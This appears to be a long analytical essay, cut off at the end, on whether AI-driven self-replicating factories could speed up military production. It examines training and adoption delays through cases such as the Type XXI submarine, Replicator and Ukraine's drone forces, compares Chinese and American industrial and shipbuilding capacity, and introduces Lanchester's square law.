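Every robot needs chips, and the most advanced chip factories are among the slowest and most complicated to build. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that, of the ways AI could speed up its own development, chip production probably has the longest delay.

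Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs and that industry can make up for a long wait by ordering more in advance. He acknowledges that he hasn't studied chips in detail and that his industry averages could hide a bottleneck.

How fast robot-run factories could copy themselves depends mostly on how much computing each robot needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes a quadrillion calculations a second, one estimate of what it takes to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips could then run about 30 robots at once, so 20 million robots would need roughly 5 million chips. Chip makers already sell more than that in a year. But the brain estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction. If the high end is right, 20 million robots would need over 500 million chips, and chip production would limit growth unless AI became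 much more efficient.

### Tasks that robots can't do

In part five of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder examines the jobs that a self-copying economy would need. These include machinists, builders and electricians, but not waiters or lawyers. He finds that more than half of the work in these jobs is either unnecessary in an automated economy or could be done by AI without a body. Another 6% is driving or operating machines, and 8% is inspection and reading instruments. The remaining third needs movement and skilled handling, and about half of that is in factories, where engineers can arrange the work to suit robots.

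Binder guesses that if companies had to automate everything today, they couldn't automate a few percent of tasks. The hardest are routing cables and working by feel in places a camera can't see.

People could do these tasks while robots do the rest. If a fraction h of the work still needs people, the same number of workers can support 1/h times as much output. In Binder's example, people still do one task in 20, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. However, the workers would have to learn the job and move to where it is.

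Missile assembly, with its many cables and connectors, may be harder to automate than the average industry. If people still had to do 30% of the work on a missile line, the same workforce could raise output only about threefold. The manufacturer could hire people from elsewhere, but training them would take time.

Economic history also suggests that the last unautomated tasks could limit growth. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their productivity would have grown 87% less between then and 2023. Machines kept improving over that period, but the improvement helped mainly because firms used machines for more tasks. A robot economy could grow very quickly for a few doublings and then slow down until somebody automated the remaining work.

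### Regulation and economists' doubts

Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, which introduces an interview with Binder, describes annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. This is plausible for rules that only cause a predictable wait. A permit application ties up very little machinery, so a company that expects to wait three years can apply three years early. Officials could slow growth much more by refusing permits or limiting the number of plants. The full wait would also delay the first round of factories, since nobody would have applied in advance.

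Binder argues that a total ban on robot factories would be hard to maintain, because any state or country that allowed them would grow richer and more powerful than its neighbours. That seems right over decades, but local objections and slow permits could matter a great deal over the few years in which a government might want to turn a new weapon into a large force.

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen, which it calls "a claim about technology rather than economics". Standard theory partly supports this interpretation. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that basic growth models predict accelerating growth if AI fully automates labour, because a larger economy also produces more new ideas. But it adds that something other than labour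 may be limiting growth today, in which case the models would overestimate future growth.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much, and that rich economies already struggle to sustain growth of 3% a year. The second point does little to weaken Binder's argument, because the workforces of those economies barely grow, and he assumes they could manufacture as many workers as they liked. The first point may well be right, but growing 30-fold takes almost five doublings, and two doublings of industrial output would already be an enormous military advantage.

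Binder's tables are good evidence that today's production methods would allow very fast growth if industry no longer needed people, but they provide much less evidence about when industry will reach that point or whether governments would allow it.

### From machinery to weapons

An economy grows fastest when it spends everything on more factories, so total output could grow quickly while no weapons are made. A government has to decide when to stop expanding and start making weapons. Suppose an automated economy could either make 100 units of weapons a year or make none and double its capacity every year. If it makes only weapons, it has 300 units after three years. If it expands for two years and makes weapons in the third, it has 400, but it has none for the first two years. If war is two years away, expanding first gains nothing. If war is four years away, three years of expansion followed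 by one of weapons would give 800 units instead of 400.

Economists call the general result the turnpike theorem. For almost any goal far enough in the future, the best plan is to grow as fast as possible first and then, near the end, switch to producing what the goal requires, much as a driver on a long trip goes out of the way to use a motorway.

Switching to weapons production takes time, though, because a steel mill can't make missile seekers and a plant that builds machine tools can't safely fill warheads. If a new missile line takes two years to reach its full rate, the government must start building it two years before it wants the missiles, while the rest of the economy is still expanding. Binder's delays cover construction and installation, but not the live firings, propellant ageing and supplier qualification that a new missile needs.

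In the early years, a country could raise weapons output faster by converting existing factories than by waiting for robot-run factories to copy themselves. American airframe production, measured by weight, rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, doubling about every nine months. It could grow that fast because it began as a tiny part of the economy and took workers, materials and machine tools from the rest. In Binder's model, energy output doubles only once in the same length of time. Self-copying factories would probably add most to weapons production from about the fifth year, when a fully mobilised country would have few civilian plants left to convert.

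## What turns delivered weapons into a usable force?

Armed forces that receive a new weapon still have to learn to use it and keep it working. A battery of the American Patriot air-defence system needs operators to watch the radar and choose targets, and maintainers to repair the electronics. It also needs interceptors, spare parts, fuel, trucks and communications links to other radars. Its officers need tactics for deciding how often to move and which targets justify firing an interceptor that costs millions of dollars. More senior commanders have to know what the battery can protect, or they may put it in the wrong place.

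### How long units take to train

Training times vary enormously between weapons. These are approximate figures for people who start without experience of the weapon:

| Unit | People | Training |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone team | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 weeks for a pilot |
| Patriot battery | About 90 | 13 weeks for launcher crews, 20 for control-station operators, 53 for repairers |
| American nuclear attack submarine | About 130 | Well over a year of courses for reactor operators, then about a year at sea to qualify fully |

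Armies can shorten some of these courses in an emergency. In early 2023, 65 Ukrainian soldiers completed Patriot training in Oklahoma in about 10 weeks. They already had air-defence experience, and allies could handle the hardest repairs.

People can often train while the factory is still making their weapons, so the times don't simply add up:

time to a ready unit = longest of (weapon delivery, individual training, bases and spare parts) + training as a unit

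Suppose that a new air-defence battery takes 24 months to deliver. Meanwhile, its repairers take 12 months of courses and its base takes six months to prepare. The whole unit then practises for three months, so it is ready after 27 months, and shorter courses would not make it ready sooner. If robot factories cut delivery to three months, the unit would still need 15 months, because it could not start practising until the repairers finished their courses. The length of training will therefore matter more if AI speeds up production.

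Much of this overlap disappears with a completely new weapon, because there are no experienced instructors and crews can't practise on the real weapon until the first ones arrive.

### The Type XXI submarine

Germany's Type XXI submarine was one of the most advanced weapons of the Second World War. Older German submarines reached only about 8 knots underwater and had to surface often. The Type XXI could reach 17 knots underwater, or travel 340 nautical miles at 5 knots without surfacing. Convoy escorts would have found it much harder to catch.

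Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the German navy, wanted the new submarine quickly. He took submarine production away from the navy's own construction office and gave it to Albert Speer's armaments ministry, according to NavWeaps. Factories built the hull in sections, which shipyards then fitted out and joined. The navy didn't wait to test a prototype. Weapons and Warfare calls this a considerable risk, because a failed design would have turned the material for 180 to 200 boats into scrap.

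Assembly was fast. One boat, U-2516, went from keel-laying to commissioning in 82 days. It then spent more than five months in service without going on a patrol, and bombs sank it at Kiel in April 1945. Most of the other boats did no better:

| Type XXI boats | Number |
|---|---|
| Planned for delivery by 1 May 1945 | 381 |
| Not built because of organisational failures | 202 |
| Not built because of bombing of shipyards | 60 |
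| Commissioned | 119 |
| – of which destroyed in training, trials or transit | 20 |
| – of which still training, fitting out or on trials | 86 |
| – of which almost ready for combat | 12 |
| – of which fully ready | 1 |

Counts differ slightly. Weapons and Warfare gives 118 completed boats, four of them ready for combat. Two boats started combat patrols in the last days of the war, and neither sank a ship.

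Poor organisation kept just over half of the planned boats from being built, and bombing prevented about a sixth more. In early 1944 many sections exceeded their tolerances and didn't fit together. Manufacturers had mostly fixed this by the second half of the year, but the early boats needed extensive rework. Delivered boats then had to go through trials and crew training in the Baltic, which British mines and later the Soviet advance disrupted. U-2511, the first to leave on patrol, did so seven months after commissioning.

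An AI designer might have caught some of the design faults, and better planning might have produced sections that fitted together, but Germany would still have needed months to train crews in safe waters. The much smaller Type XXIII did somewhat better. Six of about 60 boats went on patrol, and they sank a few ships without losing a boat on operations.

The Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter combat, had similar problems. It first flew on jet power in July 1942 and was over 150 km/h faster than the best Allied fighters. Germany built more than 1,400, but only around 300 saw combat, and even on the busiest days the air force sent up only a few dozen. Germany lacked the nickel and chromium for durable engines, so an engine often lasted only 10 to 25 hours. Fuel was short, few pilots had time to learn to handle a jet, and Allied fighters attacked the aircraft as they took off and landed.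 Hitler's demand that it carry bombs also delayed the aircraft, though probably less than the engine problems did.

### Replicator

The Pentagon's Replicator programme is a more recent test of whether a rich country can quickly put new weapons into its forces. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023 with the aim of fielding "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to help counter China's larger forces. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that, according to one former official, only hundreds had arrived by the August 2025 deadline.

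The exact number is secret. In DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025), T.S. Allen, who ran Replicator's first phase, says his team had supplied hundreds of drones and had "thousands more on contract" when he left that summer. Part of the shortfall was ordinary production delay, because factories were still making those drones.

Former officials and company executives gave The Washington Times (2025) several other explanations:

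- The Pentagon's normal buying process was too slow for a two-year deadline.
- The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the programme, favoured new firms, some of which had only prototypes.
- The Trump administration at first gave a Biden-era programme low priority.
- The armed services had to contribute, but some disliked the unit in charge.

These sources had reasons to blame one another, so none of the explanations is certain. Late budgets also hurt the programme. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' account from June 2026, Hicks and Sherman note that Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and passed no regular one for 2025. They insist the programme was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025 but say they don't know whether it later met its goal.

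The US military also struggled to work out how to use some of the systems it received in the field, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons*. Responsible Statecraft, also citing the Journal, adds that some systems were unreliable or unfinished and that the Pentagon lacked software that could control drones from different makers together. AI might solve the software problem fairly soon, but someone would still have to decide which unit owns the drones and who may order them to attack.

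Organisations to turn delivered weapons into a usable force are only now appearing. In September 2026 the US Navy opened a centre to develop tactics for uncrewed systems, train sailors and test equipment under realistic conditions. The navy's head, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said that much of its earlier work had advanced separately in different parts of the service (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). A few days later the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and new military careers for people who work with these weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives a target date of 1 October 2027 for the command, more than four years after Hicks announced Replicator.

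Money is less of an obstacle than it was. Replicator's first phase was to cost about $1 billion over two years, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth now wants $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

### Ukraine's drone forces

Ukraine built its drone units while fighting. Ordinary brigades formed their own teams after the 2022 invasion, often with donated equipment, and the country set up the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch in June 2024. The branch has kept growing. *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026) describes the formation of the 446th Unmanned Systems Brigade, which is already recruiting.

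Radio Svoboda reports that the branch has 2.5% of Ukraine's military personnel but accounts for 35% of hits on enemy targets. That is about 21 times as many hits per person as in the rest of the armed forces. This comparison overstates the branch's effectiveness, because the rest includes cooks, medics and infantry whose job is to hold ground. The branch may also get the best pilots and equipment.

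Most drone teams still belong to other units. In October 2026 the Ground Forces presented their own "Drone Forces", an integrated system rather than a separate branch. According to Ukrinform, drones account for up to 80% of the hits on enemy personnel and 70% of reconnaissance. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) reports that Russia is also expanding its equivalent branch.

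Ukraine had advantages that Replicator lacked. Its drones were simpler, it could see every day which tactics worked, and its soldiers had an obvious reason to change their habits. Even so, Ukraine took more than two years of full-scale war to create a dedicated drone branch.

### Adoption-capacity theory

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, set out his adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to the theory, how a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it costs and how much the armed forces must reorganise to use it.

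A state that can't meet either the financial or the organisational demands of an innovation will probably adopt it late, copy only part of it, or look for an ally or a countermeasure instead. Few navies have mastered aircraft carriers because they require so much money and reorganisation. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation. Horowitz also applies the theory to militant groups. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet many older groups with established methods never took it up.

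Horowitz judges an organisation's ability to change partly by how much it spends on experiments, how narrowly it defines its main task and how old it is. A navy that defines its task as sailing battleships will find carriers harder to accept than one that defines it as controlling the sea.

The theory fits Replicator quite well. The programme cost around 0.06% of the American defence budget each year, which the United States could easily afford, but the services had to share control and invent new units. Replicator is not an independent test of the theory, though, because its planners had good access to Horowitz's ideas. Hicks and Sherman say that he helped to judge whether its goal was technically feasible. The planners also anticipated resistance from the services and still appear to have missed the deadline.

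Ukraine fits the theory if war makes an army much more willing to reorganise. FPV drones cost little, and Ukraine's young, improvised drone force had few old habits to protect. But anyone who infers an organisation's flexibility from its success or failure can make the theory fit any outcome, so the theory is more useful when somebody measures flexibility beforehand.

The Type XXI is harder to explain with Horowitz's theory. Germany had an experienced submarine service, and Dönitz willingly gave up control of production to get the boats sooner. Germany adopted the weapon but still couldn't use it in time. The theory is mainly about which states adopt an innovation over years or decades, so it is much less useful for explaining defective hull sections or the last six months of a war.

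### What autonomy would change

Autonomous weapons could remove much of the training that pilots need and reduce the number of people needed to launch drones. Suppose an army uses 3 million FPV drones a year, or about 8,200 a day. If each four-person team launches five a day and works every other day, the army needs about 13,000 people. If software replaces two people in each team, that falls to about 6,600. The remaining two no longer have to wait for each flight to end, so they might launch 20 drones a day, which would cut the number by another three quarters, to about 1,600.

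Software also spreads lessons quickly. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Ukraine's military warns it will need faster innovation, including AI and autonomous systems. If enemy tactics change every three months, a six-week pilot course uses up about half the time before its lessons are outdated. A software update could give every compatible drone the new tactic overnight, but it could also give them all the same fault.

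Uncrewed aircraft still need many people on the ground. The US Air Force once estimated that it took 168 people to keep a single Predator drone on watch around the clock. Most of them maintained aircraft or analysed video. AI can now do much of the analysis, but somebody must still refuel the aircraft, load weapons and replace worn parts. General-purpose robots might eventually do this, though an airfield under attack is a much harder place to work than a factory. The 500 uncrewed combat aircraft that the Air Force wants by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026) will have the same needs.

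Transport needs grow with the number of weapons. A thousand drones the size of a Shahed-136 weigh about 200 tonnes, before counting launchers, fuel and packaging. Ukraine can move them by road, but American forces in the western Pacific would have to ship them thousands of kilometres and store them on islands within range of Chinese missiles. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Replicator's systems have enough range for the region and can operate in its weather. Hicks and Sherman mention a naval officer's call for a "sustainment revolution", in which bases, workers and foreign partnerships would grow as fast as the output of uncrewed weapons.

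Commanders may take longer to trust an autonomous weapon than a crewed one, because they can't ask it what it saw or rely on a crew's judgement when something unexpected happens. Exercises and realistic tests can build that trust, and AI could run millions of simulated battles to find likely failures. But the Pentagon has cut its testing staff. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a watchdog's finding that weapons now reach units with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive. A few unexpected failures could lead commanders to leave even reliable drones in storage.

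Frequent updates make it harder for commanders to trust the weapons, because last month's performance is a less reliable guide to how this month's version will perform. A government could save time by letting AI command the weapons as well as steer them, but it would then have to trust the AI with much larger decisions.

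## How large is China's lead in industry and shipbuilding?

A country's factories and shipyards limit how many new weapons it can make, even if it has the training and organisation to use more. China outproduces the United States in almost everything a long war would use up, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Chinese factories add about 1.6 times as much value as American ones, Chinese mills make about 12 times as much steel, and one famous estimate puts China's shipbuilding capacity at 232 times America's.

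### Value and physical output

These are approximate figures for recent years:

| Product | China | United States | Japan, South Korea and Germany together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | $4.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Crude steel, 2025 | 960 million tonnes | 82 million tonnes | 177 million tonnes |
| Machine tools, share of world output by value | A third | Under 10% | 30% |
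| Lithium-ion batteries, share of world output | 80% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Merchant ships, share of world output, 2025 | 56% | About 0.1% | Most of the rest |

Chinese yards completed more than 53 million deadweight tons of merchant ships in 2025, according to China's industry ministry, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's Shipbuilding Lead Could Provide Capacity for Naval Growth*. That is almost three times what American yards delivered in 1943, their best year of the Second World War. Chinese yards also took 69% of the world's new orders in 2025.

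DJI, a company in Shenzhen, probably makes around 70% of world commercial drone sales, and no American firm has a comparable share. China's lead in metal casting is smaller. *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared for a Possible Conflict* (Jones, 2023) reports that China produces over five times as much as the United States, and that the Pentagon depends on foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, for large cast and forged parts. China also installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States and refines most of the world's rare earths.

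Value added is what a factory's products sell for, minus the cost of the materials and parts it bought. Suppose Chinese factories make 1,000 electric motors and add $5 of value to each, while American factories make 100 and add $30 each. China makes ten times as many motors but adds only 1.7 times as much value ($5,000 against $3,000). The American motors may be better, or they may just cost more because American wages are higher. A cheap yuan also makes Chinese output look smaller in dollars.

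Physical output is a better measure than value of the capacity to make shells and simple drones, while value is more informative for jet engines and radars, where most of the work goes into precision and testing. But a large lead in tonnes of steel can also mislead, because most Chinese steel goes into buildings, machinery and cars. The United States makes about as much steel now as it did in 1944, when it was arming itself and several allies, so a shortage of ordinary steel is unlikely to stop it from rearming.

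The United States and the three allies in the table together have more manufacturing value added than China, though they make only about a quarter as much steel. *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* cites a projection that China's share of world manufacturing will reach 45% by 2030, compared with 11% for the United States. China's share was below 30% in 2024, so a rise to 45% in six years seems unlikely, at least when measured at market prices.

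### Where the figure of 232 comes from

The claim that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States comes from a US Office of Naval Intelligence briefing slide that spread online in 2023. Trevithick (2023), in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity*, confirmed with the Navy that the slide was genuine. The slide put Chinese capacity at about 23.25 million tons and American capacity at less than 100,000 tons, and the 232 figure is the ratio of the two.

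The slide measured capacity in gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, and most of China's capacity is for tankers, container ships and bulk carriers. The United States builds almost none of these, so the ratio depends on a very small American figure. If that figure had been 50,000 tons, China's lead would have been 465-fold, even with both navies unchanged.

The slide's figure for total American capacity can't include much naval work, because American yards built more than that in warships alone, about 135,000 tons a year in 2024 and 2025. Warship tons measure weight rather than volume, so the comparison is rough. A Navy spokesperson told Trevithick that the slide drew on public sources and was meant to give context and trends.

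CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* rounds the number to 230, and *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base* uses it to argue that China could replace its losses faster in a long war. The number is reasonable evidence that China has vastly more docks, cranes and shipbuilders, but very poor evidence of how many destroyers it could build.

### Warships

China's lead in naval shipbuilding is much smaller and quite recent. The tonnage figures come from a report by the French naval trade fair Euronaval, which Ruitenberg (2026) summarises in *China built more than twice naval tonnage of US in 2024-25*. Naval News' *Euronaval 2026* (2026) gives the deliveries. Breaking Defense's *China's nuclear submarine production rate surpasses that of US* (2026) gives launches counted by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, and a CNN story carried by the Californian station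 KEYT gives the number of submarines in service.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Naval tonnage built, 2022–23 | 202,520 | 245,703 |
| Naval tonnage built, 2024–25 | 636,208 | 270,509 |
| Destroyers delivered, 2024–25 | 10 | 4 |
| Nuclear attack submarines delivered, 2024–25 | 9 | 3 |
| Nuclear submarines launched, 2021–25 | 10 | 7 |
| Nuclear submarines in service, early 2025 | 12 | 65 |
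| Fleet tonnage, January 2026 | 1.44 million | 3.11 million |

Over the four years combined, China built 1.6 times as much tonnage as the United States. Two-year totals vary a lot because a few ships are very large. The aircraft carrier *Fujian*, at 80,000 tons, accounts for about an eighth of China's total for 2024–25.

The two counts of submarines are hard to reconcile. The IISS counts ten launches in five years, including two submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles, which leaves eight others. Euronaval counts nine deliveries of attack submarines in two years. China publishes no such figures, and analysts work largely from satellite photographs of a yard that builds indoors, so the lower count is probably safer.

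The American fleet still has more than twice the tonnage of the Chinese fleet. That gap shrank from 1.92 million tons to 1.67 million in the two years to January 2026, and at the same pace it would take another 13 years to close. China has more ships, though many are small. The American battle force now has 286 ships, while the Pentagon expected China's to reach 395 in 2025. China's ships are also newer. CSIS found that about 70% were launched after 2010, compared with about 25% of American ships.

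A navy's firepower depends partly on its vertical launch cells, tubes in the deck that each hold one large missile or several small ones. According to estimates from around 2024, China's surface fleet had roughly half as many cells as the US surface fleet. The gap is narrowing because the US Navy is retiring cruisers with 122 cells each, while every new Chinese destroyer adds 64 or 112.

The United States leads most clearly in submarines. Arthur (2026), in *China's new nuclear submarine breaks cover amid shipbuilding spree*, reports that American submarines are still considered superior, and the IISS researchers think Chinese submarines are limited more by their noise than by their numbers. But the researchers rely on an American naval intelligence report from 2009, and China has since launched a new class. China also has 46 diesel-electric submarines, which suit its nearby seas, while the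 United States has none.

### What civilian yards can do for a navy

A yard that builds merchant ships has docks, cranes, steel suppliers and thousands of welders, and civilian orders pay for all of them between naval contracts. American naval yards depend almost entirely on the Navy, so they can lose workers they later need when its orders pause. Chinese state yards commonly build both kinds of ship side by side. Monty Khanna, writing for an Indian think tank, describes two large docks for merchant ships at Bohai, the yard that builds China's nuclear submarines.

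Civilian yards would probably help most with repairs. A merchant yard can patch a torn hull, replace a bent shaft and get a damaged destroyer moving again, even if it can't fix the ship's radar. According to the naval intelligence slide, China has more than 50 dry docks big enough for an aircraft carrier. GAO warned in 2021 that the US Navy had not needed to repair several battle-damaged ships in quick succession since the Second World War and had given up much of its capacity to do so.

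Civilian yards can also build supply ships, landing ships and the hulls of simple warships, but they help much less with the equipment warships carry. By Euronaval's figures, new warships cost about $68,000 a ton in China and $99,000 in the United States, whereas a bulk carrier costs well under $1,000 per ton of cargo capacity. Much of a warship's extra cost is for reactors, sonar, radar, missiles and the software that connects them, all of which come from specialised suppliers.

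Bohai's history supports this. The yard already had enormous merchant docks, but it needed a second submarine hall, built between 2019 and 2022, before submarine output could rise. A submarine's pressure hull needs special steel and very careful welding, and a merchant dock is of little use for installing a reactor in secret.

### American delays and the reforms of 2026

American yards have become slower. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that a destroyer now takes about 11 years to deliver, up from five in the early 2000s, according to The Maritime Executive's *CBO*. Delays also spread from one ship to the next. *Future aircraft carrier Doris Miller delayed until 2034* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the carrier is late because the one before it is. The Navy wants two Virginia-class attack submarines a year but has been getting 1.1 to 1.2.

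US submarine repairs are slow too. Peck (2026), in *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds*, reports GAO's finding that the submarine force lost 15,000 operating days to maintenance delays in ten years. That is equivalent to about four submarines sitting idle for the whole decade.

U.S. submarine building and maintenance have recently improved. Gossrow (2026), in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*, reports that maintenance delays fell from 1,400 days in fiscal 2024 to 800 in fiscal 2025 and 500 in fiscal 2026. Two new Virginia-class submarines entered service in early 2026, and the Navy expects two more by January 2027. In July it signed contracts worth $76.6 billion for 14 submarines. Gossrow (2026), in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*, reports that the first of a new class of ballistic-missile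 submarines should now arrive in 2028, after the rate of work on it more than doubled.

The Navy supplied these figures, and some may make its progress look better than it is. At least two of the submarines it now describes as ahead of schedule are ahead of a revised schedule but behind the original one. The four deliveries in 14 months were also late submarines that finished close together. Construction hours are a steadier measure, and they rose from 22 million to nearly 29 million in a year. If output per hour and the mix of submarines stay the same, production would rise from 1.2 Virginias a year to about 1.6, still short of two.

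Money and plans are growing faster than the yards. The U.S. Navy asked for $65.8 billion for shipbuilding in fiscal 2027 and wants 398 ships by 2056. CBO puts the cost at $54 billion a year, about 40% more than Congress has usually provided. The plan includes 15 nuclear-powered battleships, and CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* finds that it would more than double the tonnage of large surface warships that yards must produce by 2035. Support for the battleships looks weak. Members of both parties were already resisting them before the November 2026 elections, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?*

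Reisener (2026), in *Fy 2027 Shipbuilding Plan Provides Stark Assessment, but Questions Remain*, attributes the removal of Navy Secretary John Phelan largely to White House frustration with slow shipbuilding.

### Help from South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan are the only American allies with merchant shipbuilding industries close to China's in scale, and both also build modern destroyers. Korean yards have overhauled US Navy supply ships since 2024. That year the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha agreed to buy a yard in Philadelphia, and in 2025 South Korea promised $150 billion for American shipbuilding as part of a trade deal. These investments will take years to produce many ships because the American yards still have to find workers and suppliers.

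Ordering ships from Korea or Japan would be quicker, but American law bars the Navy from building its vessels abroad unless the president grants a waiver. In June 2026 Congress was seeking further limits on foreign construction. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (Freymann and Halem, 2026) still recommends using allied yards, above all for support ships, which the allies can build faster and more cheaply. This seems sensible, since support ships contain fewer secrets and the United States badly needs them. The average ship in its reserve transport fleet is over 45 years old.

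The allied yards would be less dependable once a war began. They lie within range of Chinese missiles, and South Korea might stay out of a war over Taiwan. The United States would therefore gain more from ships and repairs it orders in peacetime.

### Missiles and drones

China keeps its missile production secret. Freymann and Halem write that it has stockpiled thousands of precision missiles and designed its plants to expand quickly in a crisis, but they give no production rates. Jones cites American government estimates that China has been acquiring advanced weapons five to six times as fast as the United States. Those estimates cover far more than missiles and don't show how much faster China could acquire weapons.

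The Pentagon's estimates of China's stocks provide a rough check. Its 2023 report put the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, at about 3,150 missiles, and its 2024 report at about 3,500. The rule is:

production = change in stock + missiles fired + missiles retired

If both estimates are accurate, China must have made at least 350 missiles between their dates. The true figure is higher, because China fires missiles in exercises and retires old ones, and because these totals leave out missiles on ships and aircraft. These figures don't show how fast China would make missiles in a war.

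Drones are even harder to count, but China's factories already supply motors, batteries and cameras for much of the war in Ukraine. Freymann and Halem expect that China could quickly switch civilian drone plants to military work. Small drones can't fly across the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so China would have to bring them over by ship or build larger ones. Russia took about three years to raise production of the Geran, a comparable larger drone, to 5,500 a month.

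### China's own weaknesses

China imports over 70% of its crude oil and around 80% of its iron ore, most of it by sea. Australia, an American ally, supplies more than half of the imported ore. Before the 2026 war with Iran, public estimates put China's crude oil stocks at over a billion barrels, or around 100 days of imports at 11 million barrels a day. If imports by sea stopped, rationing, pipelines from Russia and electric vehicles would make those stocks last considerably longer, and steelmakers could cut production for construction long before they ran out of steel for weapons.

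China still struggles to make some advanced products. It cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, and its C919 airliner uses Western engines. These gaps affect its military less than one might expect, because most weapons use older chips and China makes engines for its own fighters.

Shipyards have to be on the coast or a large river, so American submarines and bombers could reach many of China's. China builds all its nuclear submarines at Bohai, so losing that yard would stop their production. But attacking yards on the Chinese mainland could lead China, which has nuclear weapons, to escalate, so an American president might decide against it.

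China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam. According to a Pentagon report described by War on the Rocks, China's military services would struggle to coordinate strikes and assess the damage quickly enough. The Pentagon also reports widespread removals of generals and admirals, and the sinking of a new type of submarine beside its pier while it was preparing for sea trials (Erickson, 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*). American forces have much more recent combat experience, but none of them has fought a navy like China's.

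### How long would the war last?

In a war of a few weeks, most of China's industrial lead would come too late to matter. Both sides would fight with the weapons they had already stockpiled, so past production would matter a great deal. CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan about two dozen times, and Jones reports that American forces typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, including 4,000 JASSMs. In every run, they used up their best anti-ship missile within the first week. At the 821 JASSMs requested for fiscal 2027, replacing 4,000 would take almost five years of orders. The Iran campaign has since used up about a third of the American JASSMs.

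Freymann and Halem read the best public war games as suggesting that the United States would probably win a short war against China today, though with heavy losses.

If fighting lasted several months, as it plausibly could in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, China's lead would begin to matter in some areas. China could repair ships in its many docks, convert factories to make drones and run its missile plants around the clock. New warships would still hardly matter. If each side lost 20 destroyers, replacing them at 2024–25 delivery rates would take China four years and the United States ten. Months of fighting would also wear down the old American transport fleet.

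China's lead would matter most in a war that lasted years. China could convert merchant shipyards and car plants to military production, much as the United States did after 1940, when new aircraft factories took about two and a half years to reach full operation. The United States would have the same time to convert its own industry and draw on its allies, but it would start with far fewer shipyards and battery plants. It could also use those years to cut off China's seaborne imports of oil and ore, since a blockade of only a few weeks would have little effect.

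## Can better weapons and software make up for smaller numbers?

A country with less industry than its rival, such as the United States in a long war with China, can try to make each of its weapons more effective. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much more effective they would need to be to make up for smaller numbers.

### Lanchester's square law

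Suppose that two forces shoot at targets they can see. One side has A weapons, each of which destroys α enemy weapons a month. The other has B weapons, each of which destroys β a month. The two forces shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives αA dA = βB dB. Integrating this shows that αA² − βB² stays the same throughout the battle, so the side that starts with the larger of the two terms wins. In words:

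fighting strength = individual effectiveness × (number of weapons)²

The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. A side with 100 aircraft against 300 therefore needs aircraft that are 3² = 9 times as effective to be evenly matched. If they are only five times as effective, the smaller side has a strength of 5 × 100² = 50,000 against 300² = 90,000. The larger side wins with √(90,000 − 50,000) = 200 aircraft left.

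The square law fails when soldiers fire blindly into an area, because a crowded area gives the enemy more to hit. It also fails when the fighting breaks up into one-on-one duels. In both cases, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. Historical battles fit the square law loosely, and some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise.

| Enemy's advantage in numbers | Effectiveness needed, numbers counting once | With an exponent of 1.5 | Square law |
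|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 3 to 1 | 3 times | 5.2 times | 9 times |
| 5 to 1 | 5 times | 11 times | 25 times |
| 10 to 1 | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |

The law also assumes that every weapon can reach the enemy. Aircraft on bases too far from the fighting add nothing to the total.

Missiles need a different formula because they arrive in bursts and the target can shoot them down. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes proposed one for ships:

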